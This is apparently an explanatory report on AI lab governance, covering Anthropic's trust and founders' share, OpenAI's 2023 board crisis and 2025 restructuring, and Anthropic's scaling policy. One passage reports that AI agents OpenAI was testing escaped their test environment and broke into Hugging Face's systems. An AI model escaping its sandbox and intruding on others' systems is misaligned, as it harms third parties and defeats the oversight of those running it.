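The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell when Anthropic filed. Reed Hastings was the lead independent director. All three hold seats that the trust fills, so the directors closest to questions of safety answer to the trustees. But the three of them can't outvote the board's other four directors.

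### A vote on delaying a model

If Anthropic's safety and risk committee wanted two more months to test a finished new model and Dario Amodei wanted to release it immediately, someone would have to propose a delay and find four votes for it, because boards normally leave product releases to management. A tie would let management go ahead.

The result, and what the trustees can do about it, depends on who sides with the three directors whom the founders elect.

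| Directors against the delay | Vote on the delay | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' three | Passes 4–3 | Nothing more is necessary |
| The founders' three and one of the trust's three | Fails 3–4 | Replace its own director, which would turn the vote into 4–3 for the delay |
| The founders' three and the seventh director | Fails 3–4 | Ask the nominating committee to consent to removing the seventh director |

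To secure the delay in the second case, the trustees need to remove the dissenting director and have a successor who is ready to serve and who, after hearing both sides, agrees to delay the model. Removal alone would leave the board split 3–3, and the delay would still fail.

The removal could be quick. The trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so the trustees need only agree among themselves. Finding a replacement could take much longer, given how slowly the trust has filled its seats so far. Trustees with a willing candidate in reserve might manage it in a week or two, but a search from scratch could easily take longer than the two months of testing the committee had asked for.

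In the third case, acting quickly would not help. The trustees would need the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control, and in this example the founders want to release the model, so the trustees could only try to change someone's mind. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who object to a decision can only try to replace board members, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

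An empty seventh seat would also favour management, since the trust's three directors could at best tie a vote. A founder-controlled committee could therefore avoid a delay without a friendly seventh director, by refusing each candidate the trust proposed, though the trustees would presumably make the refusals public if they went on for long.

The trust is strongest when the seventh director already agrees with its other three directors. The board can then order the delay and, if the chief executive ignores the order, dismiss him. Founders who still wanted to release the model would have to try to override the trust itself.

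### A vote to dissolve the trust

The September 2026 charter contained no visible rule for dissolving the trust, but NPR has since reported that dissolution requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights.

Four founders can direct the Class F share, but this route requires all seven to agree, so any one of them can save the trust by refusing. In the example of the untested model, one co-founder who thought the extra testing necessary could block the override. Still, the seven have rarely been divided in public. They left OpenAI together and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, have stayed united in the five years since founding Anthropic. They also work closely together, own similar stakes and would hear the same arguments from the same colleagues, so they are less independent of each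 other than seven strangers would be.

How much protection the shareholder vote adds depends on which shares count. If it includes every vote on general shareholder matters, the founders' Class F share would supply 50.1% of the total, and seven people could dissolve the trust even if every other shareholder voted against them.

If only Class A shares count, the founders start with about 22% of the votes and need a little over 28% more for a majority. If everyone votes, that is about 36% of the Class A shares they don't own. Employees could supply much of this. NPR puts employees' combined equity at about $232 billion and each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. If the seven founders' stakes make up 22% of Class A, the whole class is worth at least about $640 billion, and employees might own as much as a third of it. Their share of the votes is probably lower, because employee equity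 often includes awards that have not yet become shares, and the $232 billion may include the founders' stakes.

Employees may also have a separate say through Class E. Before the filing, The Information reported that Anthropic planned a special class of employee stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the filing in detail and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, also describes the danger as an alliance between founders and employees. That both mention employees suggests the Class F share alone is not enough to overrule the trust.

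The most likely reading is therefore that the founders can't provide the majority alone and need support from employees, probably through Class E. The exact rule matters because employees could protect the trust from the founders under one possible version, but their votes would be irrelevant under another.

Employees are not neutral judges, even where they have a veto. They work for the founders, and much of their wealth is in Anthropic stock. OpenAI's staff, for example, helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023. But some people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and a few have made personal sacrifices to act on that worry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The founders could not assume that staff would vote to abolish a safeguard, especially during an argument about whether a model was safe.

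The new rule is stricter than the old ones because it requires all seven founders to agree, so no investor, however large, can get rid of the trust without them. The private company's charter had no such requirement, but it mostly set higher thresholds for stockholders, whereas a simple majority is now enough once the founders agree. The comparison is rough, because the old thresholds applied to amending the charter and the new one applies to dissolving the trust, and Libnanews notes that Class T has its own amendment conditions.

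Dissolving the trust would also probably take several weeks, because a listed company ordinarily has to give shareholders notice and an explanation before they vote. In that time, journalists, regulators and customers would learn that the founders of a company known for caution were trying to abolish its main safeguard. That embarrassment may deter the founders more than the number of votes required does.

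The trustees also have to consider the possibility of an override. Before backing a long and expensive delay, they would want to know whether the founders were united and how the staff felt. If both answers looked bad, they might settle for two weeks of testing even though they believed two months were necessary. The override could then affect a safety decision without anyone calling a vote, and outsiders would see only a short delay that everyone had apparently agreed on.

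### When the founders have gone

Class F has no expiry date. It lasts as long as at least three founders remain eligible, which, according to The Information, depends on their keeping a minimum number of shares. If fewer than three founders are eligible for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

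This could be a long way off. Dario Amodei is 43 and his sister is 39, so three of the seven could plausibly keep the Class F vote for another thirty years. They could still hold it after several generations of AI, long after some of them had lost touch with the technical work that made them good judges of the technology.

Once Class F is gone, ordinary Class A shareholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies used to adopt this system to deter hostile buyers, who could replace only some directors at each annual election. The trust would keep its right to choose directors, which would be a second obstacle for a buyer of Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage, though he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI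 safety body".

It is unclear what happens to the rule on dissolution in the meantime. If "all seven" means whichever founders still belong to Founder LLC, fewer people will have to agree as founders leave. If it means the original seven, one death or bitter departure might make the trust impossible to dissolve. That would protect the trust well against the founders, but it would also leave Anthropic without its intended failsafe.

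KSL also reports from the filing that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The board would then have much the same duties as at any other public benefit corporation.

### The argument over the founders' share

Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company worries about AI coming under the control of authoritarian governments or other dangerous owners, and a public listing makes it easier for an outsider to buy influence. Much of the new structure's purpose, for the founders, is to make that harder. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a bid made directly to shareholders or an attempt to remove directors, according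 to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Gadinis illustrated the danger with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He said Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duties to shareholders required them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own the company. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, but a buyer could still acquire shares and replace some of them.

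The trust covers only part of that gap. Its Class T share carries no vote on mergers or other general matters and doesn't elect the three shareholder directors. Without Class F, anyone who assembled a majority of Class A could win those votes, but with it, a buyer could acquire every Class A share on the market and still lose. The company therefore has a good argument with respect to outside buyers.

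It is much weaker when the founders are the people who need restraining. In the example of the untested model, the chief executive and his allies wanted to release the model and the trust was in the way, with no hostile bid involved. Tallarita is referring to this kind of fight when he says that founders and employees could join forces and "neutralize" the trust's control rights.

The founders would say that their record makes this unlikely. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. These pledges make it less likely that personal greed would drive a bad decision, but the founders still have a large interest in commercial success. A founder who gives away 80% of a $20 billion stake keeps $4 billion, and even one who cares only about charity has a reason to want a high share price, because the value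 of the gift depends on it.

Employees face the same pressure more directly. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most other sales have to wait, some for 180 days or longer, though some shares are released earlier in stages, partly depending on the company's financial results. In the months after the listing, a costly delay could lower the share price just before thousands of employees were free to sell. Tallarita also expects pressure from investors when a safety decision hurts the share price. They can't outvote the founders, but they can sell, which lowers the price further and makes it harder to recruit people with stock.

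Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, worries about how so much money will affect the company's culture. She told NPR that it would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". This effect is hard to measure, but it matters for the dissolution rule, which relies on the independent judgement of seven very rich founders and perhaps of their newly rich staff.

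Gadinis sees one benefit in the listing. A public company has to report its finances and faces questions from analysts, journalists and shareholders that a private one can ignore. He expects Anthropic to disclose more, partly because securities law requires it and partly to win investors' confidence. The prospectus already gives some support for this, since Anthropic had kept the terms of the trust largely private for three years and published a good deal about its governance only when it wanted to sell shares.

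### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned buyers that pursuing its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurt shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit. In an earlier version of the filing, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic went further and said that decisions might conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". It also told investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from their own.

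These warnings have some practical value. A shareholder who complained about a delayed model would have trouble claiming surprise, and directors can vote for caution more easily because the company told every buyer in advance that they might.

But the warning that Anthropic might give up profit does not commit it to doing so. It is also weak evidence that the company will, because lawyers write this part of a prospectus to cover as many bad outcomes as they can think of. In the same filing, Anthropic says that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose, and that its safeguards may be inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic tried too hard to sound like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

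Dario Amodei was much firmer at the listing ceremony. He said that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not set a test for sufficient confidence or name anyone who could hold the company to what he said.

The new voting rules do make the promise easier to keep. As long as four of the founders agree, shareholders can't elect a rival slate to the three seats they vote on or force a policy change. If Anthropic releases a model too early, its founders could blame a falling share price or a competitor's launch, but they could not say that shareholders outvoted them.

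## OpenAI under a non-profit, from the 2023 board crisis to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's non-profit board had the direct authority over management that Anthropic's trustees lack, but it could not keep Sam Altman out after dismissing him as chief executive in 2023. When the company reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for written commitments from it.

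### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit corporation funded by donations. A non-profit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to its purpose. OpenAI describes that purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They set up for-profit subsidiaries under the non-profit, moved staff into one of them and sold stakes to investors.

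*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out the terms for OpenAI's investors. They could earn at most 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the charity. OpenAI's website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". One subsidiary's partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and investors would get no rights to AGI. If the charity's directors neglected the mission, a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue them, but under Delaware law a donor could not.

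The profit cap was loose. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so a hundredfold return would be $1.3 trillion, and OpenAI would have to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap cost Microsoft anything. The more important early promise was that the board could put the mission first. That promise was strong on paper, since the directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote and did not answer to investors.

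### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. The board said Altman had hindered its oversight by not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.

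On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Investors and executives began pressing for Altman's return.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks stalled over who would sit on the board. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

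By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff of jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The letter also alleged that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

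Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

The board's reasons emerged more fully later. In December 2023, Toner said the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor and Summers publicly disputed the former directors' criticisms. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing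 Altman of a pattern of lying.

The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't compare its evidence with Toner's account. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety has a safety problem even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

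### Why a valid decision did not hold

No court overturned the board's vote, and OpenAI's own investigators accepted that the directors had the right to vote as they did. The directors lost because they needed the cooperation of people who had no legal duty to give it.

Employees had a lot of money at stake because they held equity in OpenAI, and investors were arranging to buy some of it. During the crisis, according to *Amoral Drift*, outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering marking down OpenAI's equity to zero. When a sale went through in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An engineer with shares worth $2 million at that price would have risked losing most of that money over a decision that nobody had properly explained.

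Microsoft had even more leverage. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The job offers mattered more, because they let staff threaten to resign with little risk of ending up without work. A charity's directors may decide that it is better for their company to fail than to continue dangerously, but the offers also took that option away from the board. If 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have gone on doing the same work at a company that no charity controlled, and the directors would have lost their influence over the technology without slowing it down.

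The directors also explained themselves badly. Staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who said only that he had not been candid, while a senior executive assured them that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. The directors may have had good reasons to say so little, such as the risk of a lawsuit or a wish to protect the employees who had complained. But they needed support by Monday, and a fuller explanation might have divided the staff.

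In a law class, Gadinis (2026) attributes the episode to "parallel power centers" that began to form in 2019, while the charity's board kept formal control. That seems right, and it means the weakness in the board's control was there four years before anyone tested it.

### Testing the "superstakeholder" argument

*Amoral Drift* builds a general theory from these events. It starts with an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how listed companies lose their principles. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company, planning to raise profits by running it irresponsibly. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one vote will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control learn to adopt the profitable course before a bidder does. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift", and most of their remedies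 take power away from shareholders.

OpenAI had already done that, but the chapter argues that it defended itself against the wrong people. The pressure came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who are indispensable to a company and also own a large interest in its future profits. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can vote or sell, superstakeholders can also stop the company's work.

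The theory fits the events, but so do others, and the chapter "can only speculate" about what happened. Staff paid only salaries might also have rebelled against the unexplained dismissal of a popular boss. Moving to Microsoft would have meant giving up OpenAI's prospects, so employees who threatened to move and cared only about their shares were either bluffing or thought the shares were already close to worthless. If WilmerHale was right about the cause, the dispute was also not simply a contest between safety and profit, because no release or contract depended on the vote. The crisis is good evidence for the narrower claim that a board will struggle to remove a chief executive whom both the staff and the main supplier want to keep.

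Jesse Fried and his Harvard colleague Idan Reiter give almost the opposite diagnosis in a 2026 paper. In their abstract, reproduced on LexBlog, they say OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They find one precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and say its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises the paper as a warning about unelected directors.

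OpenAI's old board could serve as their second example, since it put the company's value at risk and ended up handing control to more commercially minded successors. But one failure at an ice cream company is weak evidence, and they give little weight to the reason for having guardians, which is that most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than investors.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Fried and Reiter's supports giving mission guardians less power. *Amoral Drift* suggests changing how companies pay people, for example by giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It acknowledges that somebody has to measure safety, and that a board that is itself drifting might set easy targets. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, which is too soon for a danger that takes ten years to appear.

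The chapter was published in March 2025, when OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. It also predicted that the change would give the company wide latitude in weighing its mission against profit. The company got that latitude in ordinary business matters, but not on safety, because two public officials with no shares in OpenAI intervened.

### The plan to end the charity's control

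OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure because donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of developing AGI. Under the plan it announced in December 2024, the charity would receive a "significant" stake in the new corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original proposal would have ended the charity's oversight of the business.

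Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first appeared. Under Delaware law she represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

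Opponents challenged the plan in several ways. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian non-profits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The coalition cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, as a precedent. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman rejected the bid, but it set a public price for assets that the charity was about to give up. In April a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

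OpenAI had already dropped the most controversial part of the plan by the time it sent that response on 15 May. Early that month, it had announced that the charity would stay in control. Jennings's office, which has an interest in claiming credit, attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were also putting pressure on the company, but the attorneys general had the clearest legal power to challenge the deal, and they spent the next five months negotiating its terms.

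### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

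| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board in charge of the business | The charity's own board | A separate board, which the charity appoints |
| Investors' returns | Capped at up to 100 times their investment | No cap |
| Directors' duty in ordinary business | To the mission | To balance stockholders' returns, other people's interests and the mission |
| Directors' duty on safety and security | To the mission | To the mission alone |
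| The charity's financial interest | Profits above the caps | About 26% of the company |

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake, which would leave it easy to outvote. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors while it holds those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or create most kinds of new share that can vote on directors.

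The wording on removing directors is weaker. The agreement gives the Foundation "the power and authority" to remove them but does not call that power "sole", so other stockholders may have it too. If they do, they could remove a director they considered too cautious, though the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. Almost all of its members also sit on the company's board, so people who run the company would decide whether the charity should surrender control of it. The attorneys general obtained a partial remedy: within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to have no seat on the company's board.

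The most unusual term in OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance these interests. If a new model needs two more months of security testing, an OpenAI director may not argue for releasing it early to avoid losing customers to a competitor.

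Much then depends on what counts as a safety issue. A model that can break into computer networks clearly raises one. A contract with the Pentagon or a chatbot that produces erotica is more debatable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI product safety lead, had publicly criticised the company's plans for erotica that same week. If the directors treat such a decision as ordinary business, they can again consider revenue. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase.

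The terms also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the Foundation's directors. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over safety matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, may not join the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

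Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI can now buy computing power from other providers, so Microsoft would find it harder to paralyse the company than in 2023, but it remains a very large owner and supplier.

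Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had won. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the plan, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign counted 20 concessions and valued the rule on safety decisions most.

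### What each attorney general can still do

California's agreement works like a contract in that neither side can end it alone, and both accept that the Superior Court in San Francisco will settle any dispute. The Foundation must give Attorney General Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. If the notice leaves out material facts, the office can treat it as not yet filed. The attorney general may hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter.

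The notice would give an attorney general who disliked a transaction three weeks to study it and persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to intervene, but it would not let him veto the transaction. He would be in a fairly strong position in court, because his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights.

In Delaware, Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" containing nearly the same commitments, and she too must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. Her main power, which predates the deal, is to sue the Foundation's directors on behalf of its beneficiaries if they betray its purpose.

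Neither official is well placed to judge a particular model, because the meetings with OpenAI are months apart and neither office has a staff of AI researchers. Their powers prevent OpenAI from quietly abolishing the charity's control, but the charity decides how to use that control.

Attorneys general also have their state's economy to consider. The California agreement opens with several clauses on jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's growth in the state. Altman personally assured Bonta that the company would stay, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Asianet Newsable. Bonta may have given up nothing in exchange, but an official who wants a large employer to remain in his state has a reason to avoid a fight with it.

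### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce the founding promise in court. He had helped found OpenAI, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it had helped them. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the company had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They also stressed that Musk now owned a competitor.

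In March 2025, the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before trial. She thought the evidence on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust was too evenly balanced to justify stopping the company. But she accepted that the public would suffer serious harm if OpenAI had used charitable money to build a for-profit business.

The trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, did not help answer the question. The jury was advisory, because the judge decides claims of this kind. The jurors had to decide first whether Musk had sued too late, and to skip the other questions on the verdict form if he had. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine found that he had, and the judge adopted their verdict.

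The law allowed three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. The jury did not accept this, and OpenAI had not hidden its 2019 structure or its partnership with Microsoft.

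So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise, or whether a donor could enforce such a promise. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, warns against reading the result as a judicial endorsement of OpenAI's commercial model. But the time limit for suing favours an organisation that departs from its purpose gradually. In 2019 a donor might have thought a capped-profit subsidiary too small a change to sue over. By the time the charity was about to lose control entirely, a court could say that there had been warning signs for years.

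Musk said he would appeal. Other parts of his case, mostly about competition law, are still before the same court, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost. By mid-August 2026, she had not ruled on that request and he had not filed an appeal. She had also sent the whole dispute to mediation, so it could end in a private settlement that leaves the charitable question unanswered.

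### The Safety and Security Committee in practice

The trial produced the best public evidence of how the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held up releases on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

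This is more than anyone has shown for Anthropic's trust, and it weakens Weissman's claim that the charity never imposes anything on the business. It also suggests that the committee's power is easier to use than the 2023 board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which put every employee's future in doubt. Employees will not resign en masse because a model is released a few weeks late. But Kolter did not identify the models, say how long the delays lasted or explain what the committee had found. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up a valuable launch date or a few days in a schedule that was already slipping.

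His testimony also came before the hardest decisions of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training. In September it began to release Astra, a model it had placed in its highest risk category for cyberattacks.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the public record early that September and could not establish whether the committee had known of the earlier failures in the test environment or had any role in the decisions that led to the break-in. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. The campaign's review describes the pauses and the plans for Astra as the company's decisions and records no involvement by the committee, though it may have taken part privately. The committee's approval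 right seems to cover a release like Astra's, but neither the contract containing that right nor the resolution defining the committee's authority is public.

The same review found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help with this oversight. The Foundation had no chief executive either. The committee's members are part-time directors who would have to judge a failure involving some 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. They can ask the company's staff for help, but those are the people whose work they are checking. When lawyers at the trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, but the restructuring terms give the Foundation a larger role in safety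 than he described.

Kolter was still the only director without a seat on both boards. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second, but the two directors it added that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Both also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In a dispute over a costly delay, most of the Foundation's directors would be overruling a board they also sit on. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and reads the record critically, but OpenAI could answer most of its questions by publishing the documents. The company's first annual public report on its mission, due that autumn, would be an obvious place to publish them.

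### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has reportedly been planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would dilute the Foundation's stake but would not by itself end its control, because the power to appoint directors belongs to the Class N shares, however many ordinary shares the company sells.

The danger is that OpenAI might change its governance before it lists its shares. Anthropic created its founders' share only weeks before its own listing. If OpenAI wanted to give Altman or a group of investors a comparable vote on directors, it would need the Foundation's written approval. Both attorneys general would also get 21 days' notice if the change took away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakened the Class N shares. No public official is known to have had a similar right to notice at Anthropic. Even so, the protection works only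 if the Foundation's directors refuse the change or an attorney general is willing to go to court while bankers and investors wait for the sale.

The committee's position is less secure because its approval right rests on a private contract. OpenAI must promptly send California any material amendment, and the Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. But nothing made public confirms that the contract would continue unchanged after a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say that it will.

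A listing would also expose OpenAI to the market pressure that Anthropic now faces, as well as the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. The charter's rule on safety forbids the directors to consider the share price, which would give them a good legal defence. But they would still need employees to stay after a decision that cost those employees money.

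## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training new models or withhold them from release if its safeguards were inadequate for the models' dangers. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one, which can lapse when a competitor is close behind.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

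Version 1.0 covered only catastrophes directly caused by a model, which Anthropic (2023) took to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic modeled the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions.

A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, because any help it gave with biological weapons was too unreliable to matter much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it by the time its models reached ASL-3.

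Some precautions applied to merely possessing a model, and others to using it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic could release the model, outside experts had to spend many hours trying to get dangerous help from it and fail.

The scheme depended on noticing a capability threshold before crossing it. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in its "effective compute," a measure of computing power adjusted for better training methods. It also designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests would trigger at about 100. A model that did not trigger them at 99 units would face its next test at 396, still well short of 600.

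If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and study the risk. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could resume after writing a better one and updating the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic had to lock down access to the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

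Anthropic also said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, so it could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

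Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish each change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the trust every quarter on how well the company was complying. Version 1.0 gave nobody outside Anthropic a way to enforce the policy.

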